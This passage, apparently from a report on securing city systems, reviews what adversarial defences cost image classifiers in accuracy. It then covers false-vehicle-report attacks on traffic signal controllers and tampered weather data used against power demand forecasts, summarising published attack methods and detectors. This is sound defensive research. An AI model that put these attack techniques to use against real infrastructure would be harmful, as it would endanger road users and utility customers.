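The defended models come from RobustBench, which lists each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture and year, and whether its designers used extra training data. Bunzel used four RobustBench rankings, each for one image collection and one perturbation budget. Two allow changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes. A third allows up to 4 steps on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

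The fourth ranking also uses CIFAR-10 but limits the overall size of the change to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value can shift by about 2.3 brightness steps, so this attack is weaker than one that can shift every value by 8 steps.

For undefended models, Bunzel took the best result, the median result and the median of the top ten from Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores. Bunzel also compared each defended model with the best undefended model available in the year the defended one was published, and with an undefended network of the same architecture. The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 of the 186 models, used a related architecture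 for 94, and found no match for two.

The table gives average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The same-architecture column covers only exact matches, while the last two columns cover every model in the ranking.

| Images and budget | Defended models | Exact matches | Loss against same architecture | Loss against best undefended model | Mean robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
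| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 98 | 41 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 38 | 10 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 30 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 |

With the same budget and kind of picture, the accuracy loss is nearly twice as large for 100 classes as for ten. Losses also vary widely around the averages, from 2.2 to 15.8 points among the exact matches in the first row. On ImageNet the loss reaches 20.5 points, although one defended model was 0.4 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

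### Why the best undefended model is a harder comparison

Comparing defended models with the best undefended one overstates the accuracy lost to the defence. The defended ImageNet models have a mean clean accuracy of 73.1%, which is 17.9 points below the best undefended model's 91.0%. Undefended networks of the same design as the defended ones average about 81.6%, so the defence accounts for only 8.5 points of the gap. The other 9.4 points arise because researchers tested their defences on networks that were already much less accurate than the best model.

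Adjusting for the year of publication barely changes the result. The best undefended CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020 and the best ImageNet model from 2022, so most defended models are compared with the same undefended model either way. Excluding undefended models trained on extra data doesn't change the best score in any of the four rankings. This may mean the filter works poorly, since Bunzel relied on Papers with Code's labels and warns that they are imperfect.

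The same-architecture figure is the relevant one for a city that already has a model and is considering adversarial training. If the city is buying a new system, it should compare the defended product with the best undefended product its hardware can run, which is unlikely to be the ImageNet leader if that hardware is a small computer on a lamp post.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Bunzel is the only author and matched the architectures by hand, which leaves room for mistakes. In an earlier version, a wrong figure for an undefended network made one defended model look 21 points better than its counterpart.

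The approximate matches are a larger source of doubt. Bunzel compares defended versions of WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, with an undefended WideResNet-40-8, which is much smaller and has 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On this comparison, the most robust model in the CIFAR-10 ranking that limits the overall change to 0.5 is 0.17 points more accurate than the undefended one. Every defended model with an exact match in that ranking loses at least 0.84 points, so the apparent gain may come from using a weak substitute.

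Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, although at least one of the defended networks has a modified first stage. The undefended ImageNet scores from the main software library come from its original training recipe instead of its improved one, which probably makes the performance loss look smaller than it is.

The lists of undefended CIFAR models have only 20 to 22 entries, and some are clearly incomplete. The best CIFAR-10 result they include up to 2018 is 93.57%, which is lower than the 96.0% the benchmark uses for a network from 2016. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%. However, the averages and gaps in the tables are consistent with one another.

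No defended model in the benchmark is more recent than 2024. None of the images comes from a city system, and photographs of frogs and aeroplanes are a poor substitute for footage of a wet junction at night. Wang and colleagues' study of sparse fine-tuning provides some evidence on degraded images, using test photographs with severe artificial corruption. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy by 11.2 points on ordinary images and by 7.4 points on corrupted ones (from 77.0% to 69.6%). On Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, it reduced accuracy on corrupted images by almost half, from 35.2% to 19.5%.

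### More data and larger networks

Defended models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 25 points behind the best undefended model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, less than 14 points behind. The most robust models tend to be among the more accurate. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10, at 8 steps per pixel, average 5.9 points behind the best undefended model, compared with 12.0 for the whole ranking. On CIFAR-100, however, the top ten are still 21.2 points behind.

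About a quarter of the defended models in the two 8-step CIFAR rankings used extra training data. Others have benefited from synthetic images, which *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists among the advances in adversarial training. Every added image, real or synthetic, needs a new attack each time it is used in training, so more images require more computation. RobustBench does not record training computation, so Bunzel cannot show how much each point of accuracy requires. Raghunathan's group found that extra data also helps undefended models, so comparing a defended model trained with extra data to an undefended one trained without it understates the effect of the defence.

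Larger networks are more accurate, but defending them can reduce accuracy by just as much. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained two image models of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with 21.4 million parameters and one with 85.2 million. Clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 83.1% in the smaller model and from 96.3% to 85.0% in the larger. Quadrupling the size raised clean accuracy by about 2 points with or without the defence, so the loss stayed at around 11 points. The larger defended model's robust accuracy was only slightly higher, at 41.2% compared with 40.5%. A third model of a different design, about as large as the second, lost 15.3 points of clean accuracy.

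Bai and colleagues trained an enlarged network with TRADES and found that neither its clean nor its robust accuracy improved. They think the original training settings no longer suited the larger network. Very large networks rank highest on RobustBench, so size can help, but larger networks require finding new training settings and need more computing for every prediction.

### Combining an accurate model with a robust one

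A different approach leaves both kinds of model as they are and combines their answers. According to Bai and colleagues, companies rarely deploy robust models because they do not want to give up accuracy. Their method, MixedNUTS, runs an accurate undefended model alongside a robust one and mixes the probabilities that the two assign to each class:

combined probability = (1 − α) × accurate model's probability + α × robust model's probability

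The robust model's weight, α, is at least one half, so its output counts at least as much as the accurate model's. The method works because robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS increases this difference by adjusting the robust model's scores with a formula that has only three parameters. It also assigns all of the accurate model's probability to one class.

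Suppose α, the weight on the robust model, is 0.6 and the picture is an ordinary photograph of a dog. The robust model has low confidence and gives "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.40, while the accurate model predicts "dog". The total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 for "dog" and 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 for "cat", so the combination is right. Now suppose an attack makes the accurate model predict "cat", but the robust model has high confidence and gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The total is 0.54 for "dog" and 0.43 for "cat", so the combination is right again.

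On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised the robust model's clean accuracy by 7.86 points, from about 75% to 83%, and lowered its robust accuracy by 0.87 points. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where it removed 28.5% and 12.1% of the robust model's errors on unaltered images but increased errors under attack by 4.7% and 2.6%. In Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 ranking, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best undefended model, trailing it by 4.3 points.

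MixedNUTS needs no new training, but the operator has to store and run two networks, which increases the computation for each image by at least 24.8% over the robust model alone. To choose the settings, the operator first has to attack 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three for ImageNet on one graphics processor. Bai and colleagues also used an accurate model trained on extra data, so some of the improvement comes from that data.

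They tested the combination with a version of AutoAttack that they had adapted to it. That is better than using the standard attack, but Tramèr's group showed that designers' own adaptive tests have missed weaknesses before.

### Training methods from 2026

Newer training methods have brought smaller gains. Wang and colleagues' *Robust Alignment* weakens the attacks on borderline training images. It also makes two differently cropped or recoloured copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The network learns to give the blended image an answer midway between its answers for the two unattacked copies. This discourages abrupt changes in the network's output, but requires two attacks per image.

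On CIFAR-10, a small network called ResNet-18 reached 83.7% clean and 47.9% robust accuracy with this method, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% with ordinary adversarial training. Bunzel reports 93.0% clean accuracy for the undefended network. This suggests that the method reduced the loss in clean accuracy from about 10.1 points to 9.3, although the two sources may have used different training settings. On a larger network, clean accuracy stayed at 87.5% and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

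The sparse method by Wang and colleagues, which updates only a small share of the parameters, mainly saves memory. It cut peak memory use during training by 15% but took as long as full adversarial training. With the usual training objective, it reduced clean accuracy by a further 2.5 points. With TRADES, it reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 41.0% robust accuracy, compared with 86.2% and 41.4% for training all the parameters. Its clean accuracy was still 9.3 points below the undefended model's, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

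### Certified protection against patches

All the robust scores above are for faint changes spread over a picture. Defences against printed patches can lose much less clean accuracy, because the attacker controls only one part of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide different parts of the picture in turn and compare a classifier's answers. By default, the procedure uses 36 mask positions:

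1. Classify 36 copies of the picture, each with a blank square mask in a different position. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, take a copy whose answer differs from the most common one, and add a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If the answer never changes, output it. If it does, try the next dissenting copy.
3. If no dissenting copy passes this test, output the most common answer from the first step.

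The masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the first mask hides the patch, a second mask covers only harmless parts of the picture, and the classifier should still give the correct answer. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and restore the correct answer, so a wrong answer cannot pass the test in the second step.

The proof requires the classifier to classify the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) notes that the defence works with any classifier because it masks the image itself.

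Mask size determines how much computing the defence needs. To catch every patch up to p pixels wide, masks placed s pixels apart must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the picture is 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the masks are 33 pixels apart and 64 pixels wide, and each hides 8% of the image. Using only two positions in each direction would take less computing, but each mask would hide a third of the image, often including much of the object.

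The table shows ImageNet results for a model with 84.8% clean accuracy when undefended. All figures are percentages, and the last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.

| Patches covered by the proof | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| One square, 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| One square, 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 85.4 | 49.8 |
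| Two squares, 1% each | 83.8 | 45.8 |

PatchCleanser loses about one point of clean accuracy when defending against a single square patch. The best earlier certified defence that Xiang and colleagues tested against a 2% patch had 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. But PatchCleanser needs far more computing, taking 672 milliseconds per image. In that time, a camera at 25 frames a second records about 17 frames and a car at 30 mph covers 9 metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3% and clean accuracy to 82.7%. The researchers suggest checking only some frames of a video or dividing the masked copies among several processors.

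The operator also has to estimate the largest likely patch in advance. Certified accuracy falls gradually as the estimate rises, but the proof can fail if the real patch is larger than estimated. For a patch covering a quarter of the image, certified accuracy is 20.5%. The method classifies whole pictures, so a city could use it on a cropped road sign but not, in this form, to find every pedestrian in a street scene.

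When an earlier masking method, Minority Reports, suspects a patch, it only raises an alarm. This is easier to guarantee, and in the same tests it reached 74.3% certified accuracy for a 2% patch. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which might be acceptable in a control room where staff can look at the picture, but much less so in a driverless vehicle.

### When a defence pays

The break-even point for the certified road-sign defence by Saxena's group, with about 38% of images attacked, is one case of a more general calculation. Suppose that attackers alter a share q of all inputs, and that the undefended model gets every altered input wrong. Let e be its error rate on unaltered inputs, c the clean accuracy that the defence loses, and r the defended model's robust accuracy. The overall error rates are

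undefended: q + (1 − q) × e

defended: q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × (e + c)

The defended model makes fewer errors when q × r is greater than (1 − q) × c, which means when

q > c / (c + r)

With the ImageNet averages, the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 8.52 points (c) and prevents errors on 46.69% of altered images (r), so it breaks even when about 15% of images are altered (8.52 / 55.21). If attackers altered 1% of 10,000 images, the defence would prevent about 47 errors on the 100 altered images and cause about 843 on the others.

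If each error under attack does h times as much harm as an ordinary error, the condition becomes q > c / (c + h × r). For h = 100, the break-even share for ImageNet falls to about 0.2%, or one image in 550.

The table shows the same calculation for the other rankings and for two of Wang and colleagues' tests, both of which used the larger of their two image models.

| Comparison | Clean loss (points) | Robust accuracy (%) | Break-even share, equal harm | Break-even share, 100 times the harm |
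|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 7.92 | 53.44 | 13% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, overall change of 0.5 | 4.04 | 76.36 | 5% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 13.96 | 32.12 | 30% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 8.52 | 46.69 | 15% | 0.18% |
| One model, CIFAR-10 | 11.22 | 41.16 | 21% | 0.27% |
| Same model, Tiny ImageNet | 22.12 | 14.92 | 60% | 1.5% |

The three CIFAR averages are rough, because the clean loss covers only exact matches and the robust accuracy covers the whole ranking. The last two rows are more reliable because they compare a single network with and without adversarial training, and the researchers confirmed that AutoAttack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Bunzel did not test whether AutoAttack does the same to the undefended ImageNet models.

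By the same calculation, PatchCleanser breaks even when attackers add patches covering 2% of the image to about 1.4% of images, or to 0.014% if errors under attack do 100 times as much harm as other errors. This assumes that a patch always fools the undefended model. The true thresholds could be lower, because the defence may also withstand patches on images that it can't certify.

The assumption that attacks always succeed favours the defence. If the undefended model still gets a share u of altered inputs right, the defence breaks even when altered inputs make up c / (c + r − u) of all inputs, where c is the accuracy it loses on unaltered inputs and r is the share of altered inputs the defended model gets right. The break-even share was so high for the sign classifier that Saxena's group tested because the undefended version still read most patched signs correctly. Attacks using altered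 signs also failed in most tests on production cars. If the undefended model does at least as well as the defended one under realistic attacks, the defence never reduces errors, no matter how common attacks are.

The calculation also treats the attacked share as fixed, but attackers may give up when a defence makes success less likely, or switch to a method it doesn't cover. It leaves out the cost of training and extra hardware, the effect of slower responses, and the possibility that a cheaper measure, such as a second camera or regular sign inspections, would prevent the same harm. An average loss of 8.5 points may also fall mostly on a few classes, which matters because missing more cyclists is worse than confusing two models of van.

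Few cities know how often anyone attacks their systems, or how much more harm the resulting errors would do than ordinary ones. If a camera sees 10,000 people a day, about 18 of them would need to wear an effective pattern for the attacked share to reach 0.18%. If attackers altered only one input in a million, a defence with the ImageNet averages would be worth using only if an error under attack did about 180,000 times the harm of an ordinary one. That might be true if the attack caused a fatal crash and the ordinary error was a miscounted van, but not if both were equally serious failures to see a pedestrian.

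## Traffic signals that rely on reports from vehicles

Some newer traffic signal controllers get traffic data from messages that vehicles broadcast by radio, so anyone who can send a false message may influence which approach gets a green light. People wait longer at red lights when an attack succeeds or when a defence makes the signal work less well. Researchers have measured in simulation how much delay false messages cause, but they have less often measured how much delay a defence adds when there is no attack.

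### How a learned controller chooses a green light

Fixed-time signals repeat a plan that engineers work out from past traffic counts. Actuated signals extend or end each green according to the vehicles that detectors register. A learned controller develops rules by reinforcement learning. It runs a simulated junction thousands of times and receives a reward, a number that scores the effect of its choices on traffic. Training makes the choices that earn higher rewards more likely.

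Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, describe a typical design for a junction with four approaches and two controlled lanes on each. Every 10 seconds the controller receives 16 numbers, which are the queue length in each of the eight lanes and the time that the first vehicle in each queue has waited. A small neural network uses them to choose one of eight phases, each a set of green lights that do not conflict. If the phase changes, yellow lights take up the first 3 seconds. The reward is

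reward = (W before − W now) / 200 + (Q before − Q now) / 40

where W is the total waiting time of the first vehicles, in seconds, and Q is the number of vehicles queuing. If W falls from 260 to 180 and Q from 30 to 26, the reward is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The simulator calculates the reward from the true traffic, but the controller chooses its phases from what vehicles report.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) compared learned control with actuated control, a harder test than the usual comparison with fixed timing. Although they optimised the actuated timings for the traffic at a simulated junction, the learned controller reduced average delay by 11.1% to 31.7%, depending on the movement (for example, a left turn from the east).

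The junction was hypothetical, and the gain depends on traffic levels. In light traffic, minimum green times leave little to optimise, and in very heavy traffic both kinds of control behave much like fixed timing. A controller trained on one traffic pattern also did worse than actuated control on two eastbound movements when the researchers changed the pattern substantially.

### One false vehicle on the I-SIG system

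The best-known attack on these signals targeted I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that uses a conventional optimisation program rather than machine learning. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and the program estimates when each will arrive and searches for the signal plan with the least total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG reduced delay by 26.6%.

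In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) assumed that an attacker controls the radio unit in one vehicle near the junction. The unit has a valid digital certificate, so the signal control system, I-SIG, accepts its messages as genuine, but the attacker can falsify the position and speed in them. I-SIG enforces minimum and maximum green times in hardware and gives green only to compatible movements, so the attack can create congestion but not conflicting green lights.

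By default, I-SIG plans two stages ahead, which gives each movement only one turn. It first finds the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay. If the attacker reports a vehicle that will arrive late, the program holds the green for it while real vehicles wait elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues tried every possible false report on recorded moments of simulated traffic, the most harmful one raised total delay by 68.1% on average. This made delay 23.4% higher than without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

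Planning five stages ahead reduced the attack's effect to 11.5% when every vehicle was connected. Two-stage planning also caused 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning in ordinary traffic. The developers had chosen two stages because their roadside computers were too slow to plan further ahead. A plan has to be ready within about 5 to 7 seconds, and even three stages took more than 3 seconds before allowing for communication and other processing. To gain this robustness, the city would need to buy a faster computer for each junction, but it would not have to accept longer delays.

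That solution fails while many vehicles still lack the radio units, a period that US officials expected to last 25 to 30 years. I-SIG then has to estimate how many unconnected vehicles are present. If a connected vehicle reports that it has stopped far from the junction, the program counts a full queue of vehicles in front of it, so one false message can add dozens of nonexistent vehicles to the estimate.

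Chen and colleagues simulated an hour of continuous attacks at a real junction, using traffic counts from their own video. The table shows how much total delay increased in each setting under the attack they had developed for it.

| Vehicles connected | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

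Five-stage planning does worse in mixed traffic because it can postpone serving some vehicles, and the attacker can then delay the same vehicles again. Left-turn queues eventually spilled out of their lanes and blocked traffic going straight. In the worst period of one simulation, about 22% of vehicles took more than 7 minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

Keeping a traffic signal's control logic secret might not stop attacks that use false vehicle reports. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who cannot see the I-SIG signal system's control logic and so trains a substitute model to imitate it.

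### Invented queues at a junction in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a substitute model at all. They trained the controller described above on a simulation of a real junction in Cologne, then reported false vehicles on one approach. The attacker could add up to 10 or 20 vehicles to the reported queue in each of that approach's two lanes, but could not remove real vehicles or change reports from other approaches. To do this, the attacker would need to control a device that reports the whole queue or use several false vehicle identities. The researchers do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pose as 20.

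The researchers compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One trained a substitute model on the queues it observed on its own approach and the phases the controller chose. It then chose each false report by running projected gradient ascent on the substitute, the same stepwise procedure used in PGD attacks on images. Another attacker always reported the largest queue allowed. The table shows the average waiting time across the network, which was 5.3 seconds without an attack.

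| Attacker | 10 invented vehicles per lane | 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a random number of vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Uses a substitute model, sees one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Uses a substitute model, sees every approach | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always reports the largest queue allowed | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Has the controller's parameters, same limits on reports | 17.0 | – |
| Has the controller's parameters, can alter every input | 56.4 | – |

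The last two rows come from a separate set of runs, in which the attack using the substitute model produced an average wait of 16.4 seconds. An attacker with full access to the controller therefore did barely better than one with an imitation of it, and no better than one who knew nothing about it and exaggerated as much as possible.

Knowledge of the model made so little difference because the attacker could change only two numbers, and could only increase them. A longer reported queue generally gets more green time, so the best choice is usually the maximum, and using the gradient leads to the same choice. An attacker altering an image, by contrast, needs the gradient to work out whether to brighten or darken each of thousands of pixels.

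Random inflation was weaker because it often fell well short of the limit. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the limit, the attacker with a limit of 20 would have added about 10 vehicles per lane on average. That attacker's result of 16.2 seconds is close to the 17.5 seconds from always adding 10.

The attacker who could alter every input did far more damage because it could hide real queues as well as invent false ones. Someone at the roadside cannot erase other vehicles' messages this way, so the 56.4-second figure is a poor estimate of the practical risk. An attacker with a substitute model can still choose between causing general disruption and getting more green time, and needed to send false reports at only 77% of decisions.

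Most of the harm fell on other drivers. With 10 invented vehicles per lane, the attacker's approach had a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%. Average waiting there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, but on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A driver would gain little from this at one junction. The motive is stronger in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), where a group of vehicles learns to send false reports that shorten their combined travel time across a network.

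The controller in the table was more vulnerable than most. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, 10 invented vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The attack also worked with 20% more or less traffic. All these results are for one simulated junction.

### Checking reports against the road

Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reported queues are plausible, for instance by limiting how fast a queue can grow, but they do not test this. Płaczek and Bernas (2017), in *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control*, had already looked for ways to detect invented vehicles in messages to traffic signals. Checking messages alone may not be enough, because an attacker can make a false vehicle appear to drive normally. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended comparing reports with data from city-controlled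 sensors, such as the detectors already buried at many stop lines.

Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, built a detector of this kind for I-SIG. Roadside cameras can track vehicles up to about 90 metres away, but radio messages arrive from 300 metres or more, and the original attacks placed false vehicles beyond the cameras' range. The detector uses a standard traffic model to check those vehicles:

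1. Compare reported positions with what the cameras see.
2. For a vehicle beyond the cameras' range, estimate where it should be from the vehicle in front. The expected gap is the speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, plus a stopping distance. At 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of 1.4 seconds and a stopping distance of 8 metres, the gap is 22 metres.
3. Select the five vehicles whose reports differ most from these estimates.
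4. Recalculate the signal plan without each of the five. If removing a vehicle reduces the estimated total delay by more than a set percentage, flag it as false.

The fourth step is needed because honest drivers sometimes behave unusually, such as when changing lanes. The percentage set in that step determines the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The table shows the share of attacks detected at four false-alarm rates.

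| Vehicles connected | 7% false alarms | 3% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 96.0% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 82.0% | 69.6% | 0% |

Each simulation lasted 67 minutes and included about 70 to 140 signal plans, so a 7% rate would mean roughly five to ten false alarms. Shen and colleagues do not measure how these would affect delay in normal traffic. If the system only ignored the flagged vehicle for one plan, the effect might be small. Many false alarms involved an honest vehicle that had stopped in an empty lane while waiting to join the next one, and removing it from the data improved the plan. If the city responded by revoking the vehicle's certificate, a false alarm would be much more serious for the owner.

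The detector is fast enough for live use. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the checks took at most about 15 seconds, and a signal stage lasts at least 22. This leaves about 6 seconds for unconnected vehicles to come into the cameras' view. With that limit, the false-alarm rate at a 98.1% detection rate rose by up to 5 percentage points. A false report could still influence one stage before the detector flagged it, but the severe congestion in Chen's simulation took about 18 minutes to develop.

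Shen and colleagues tested only the two original attacks on I-SIG. An adaptive attacker could place the false vehicle closer to where the traffic model expects one, which would probably cause less delay but be harder to detect. The detector might also work against the Cologne attack, although the study did not test this. Twenty stationary vehicles take up about 160 metres at 8 metres each. A camera with a 90-metre range would therefore show empty road where the first 11 should be, unless real vehicles were already queued there.

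### Repairing the data or training for attacks

Detecting a false report still leaves the controller without a reliable reading. The defence in *MDRC* therefore reconstructs the likely traffic state and passes it to the unchanged controller. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data into realistic data in a series of small steps. The model is trained on data from several cities so that it can work in a new one with little or no local data.

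In simulations based on real traffic data from seven road networks, MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.77% under attack and by 12.75% when sensors failed. In a test with physical sensors and a commercial signal controller, it needed about 38 milliseconds of processing in each one-second control cycle.

MDRC relies on a separate detector to flag suspect data. The attack simulations skipped the detector and applied the repair directly to corrupted data, so the results do not include the effect of missed attacks. In normal traffic, the defence should add delay only after a false alarm, when the controller would use a reconstruction instead of accurate readings. The added delay depends on both the detector and the quality of the reconstruction.

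Robust training changes the controller itself. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that learned controllers must be trained on demand surges, road incidents and sensor failures to handle them. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) combined two kinds of learned controller to make the system less sensitive to failed sensors and unfamiliar traffic.

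Kwesiga's group trained a second controller on three traffic patterns instead of one. It beat actuated control on most movements even when the traffic was very different, and it did about as well as the specialised controller on the familiar pattern. The largest loss was on one left turn, where the advantage over actuated control fell from 29.7% to 23.4%. Training took longer, stabilising after about 1,250 simulated hours instead of fewer than 500. This suggests that preparing for varied traffic need not add much delay, but the researchers did not test false reports.

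Training against a deliberate attacker is harder, because a strong attack can leave the controller with nothing useful to learn. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this tends to produce overcautious behaviour. An extremely cautious traffic signal might ignore the reports and give each approach a turn, much like fixed timing.

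Their solution adjusts the attack to the situation, so that the controller can still obtain

reward under the worst attack + α × (normal reward − reward under the worst attack)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the best possible reward is normally 100 but only 20 under the worst attack, an α of 0.3 means that a training attack has to leave at least 44 within reach. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α gave robustness without reducing normal performance. They developed the method for reinforcement learning in general, so its effect on traffic delay is unknown.

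### Falling back to simpler timing

A city can also stop using vehicle reports, permanently or whenever it suspects an attack. Fixed timing is immune to false reports because it uses no live data, but at the Cologne junction it produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds. The learned controller averaged 28.4 seconds even under the strongest attack tested with 20 invented vehicles per lane. Fixed timing was the better choice only against the unrealistic attacker who could alter every input. Saleh and colleagues do not explain how they set the fixed plan, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

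Actuated control is a more promising fallback if it uses detectors in the road that the attacker cannot falsify. Kwesiga's results imply that switching from learned to actuated control would raise delay by about 12% to 46%, depending on the traffic movement. By comparison, 20 fake vehicles per lane made the average wait in Cologne more than five times as long.

Together, these results suggest that permanently choosing actuated control would reduce overall delay only if attacks were under way more than roughly 3% to 11% of the time, assuming the same proportions applied at one junction. For I-SIG with its default settings and every vehicle connected, the break-even point for returning to the previous signals is about 53%, because the attack does less damage relative to the system's normal benefit. These figures combine different junctions and measures of delay, so they give only a rough sense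 of scale.

Temporary fallback should add much less delay in normal traffic. If a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate switched the signals to actuated control for one planning round after each alarm, average delay would rise by roughly 1% to 3%. An attacker who triggered the alarm on purpose could worsen performance only by the difference between learned and actuated control. Nobody has tested this combination against an adaptive attacker, and frequent switching might disrupt traffic.

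This arrangement depends on keeping the roadside sensors. Płaczek and Bernas list the sensors' high installation and maintenance costs among the reasons for using vehicle reports instead. A city that removed the sensors to save money would lose an independent check on the reports. It would also lose the detectors that actuated control needs, so its fallback would be fixed timing.

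## Power and water networks fed false measurements

Utility operators cannot see most of their network directly, so they depend on meters and sensors. Attackers can mislead the operators' software by falsifying these measurements, a technique called false data injection, much as reports of nonexistent vehicles can mislead a traffic signal controlled by machine learning.

Utilities use learned models to forecast demand, control voltage and detect anomalies. If a forecast of electricity demand is too high, the utility pays to run generators it does not need, and if it is too low, the utility may have to cut off some customers. A voltage controller adjusts equipment to keep a local network's voltage within limits, and wrong settings can damage appliances or waste energy in the wires. An anomaly detector flags readings that suggest a fault or sabotage. If it misses one, a pump may keep filling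 a full tank, and a false alarm sends staff to look for a problem that does not exist.

Utilities already had ways to check their measurements. Suppose 100 megawatts (MW) flows into a junction and leaves on two lines carrying 60 MW and 40 MW. If an attacker changes the 60 MW reading to 50, 10 MW is unaccounted for and the software flags the error. Changing the 40 MW reading to 50 as well makes the figures balance. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, mention a large body of research on such coordinated changes. Their own attack alters the weather forecast instead of the meter readings.

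### Demand forecasts and the weather

Electricity demand depends heavily on temperature, and utilities often get weather forecasts from outside companies over the internet. Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks to forecast Switzerland's electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and the weather in its main cities. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C) but did not know the models' parameters. Attacks built using a substitute model raised the average error from 1.5–1.7% to 9.0–12.7%, and attacks built by querying the real model raised it to 11.7–13.1%.

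The researchers then simulated a power system with seven generators. Each day, the operator chose which generators to run the next day, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. When the attacker lowered the forecasts, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 of 70 days with the substitute model and on 22 with queries. The reserve was too small because the forecasts could be more than 1,000 MW too low. For example, the reserve on a forecast of 8,000 MW is 240 MW, so if demand reaches 9,000 MW, the operator is 760 MW short unless the generators already running have additional spare capacity.

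Raising the forecasts mainly increased operating costs, on some days by roughly $290,000 to $360,000, or four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000.

These results probably overstate the danger, because the attacker's substitute model was trained on the same data as the real one, and the simulated operator could not start another generator or import power once the day had begun.

A much smaller error can do harm after a blackout because the network has little spare capacity. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated the recovery of a standard test network in four sections. The forecasting model used 288 weather values from four kinds of measurement over 72 hours. Altering four to eight of these values made the recovery plan unworkable in three of the sections. In the worst case, 81% of demand remained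 unmet.

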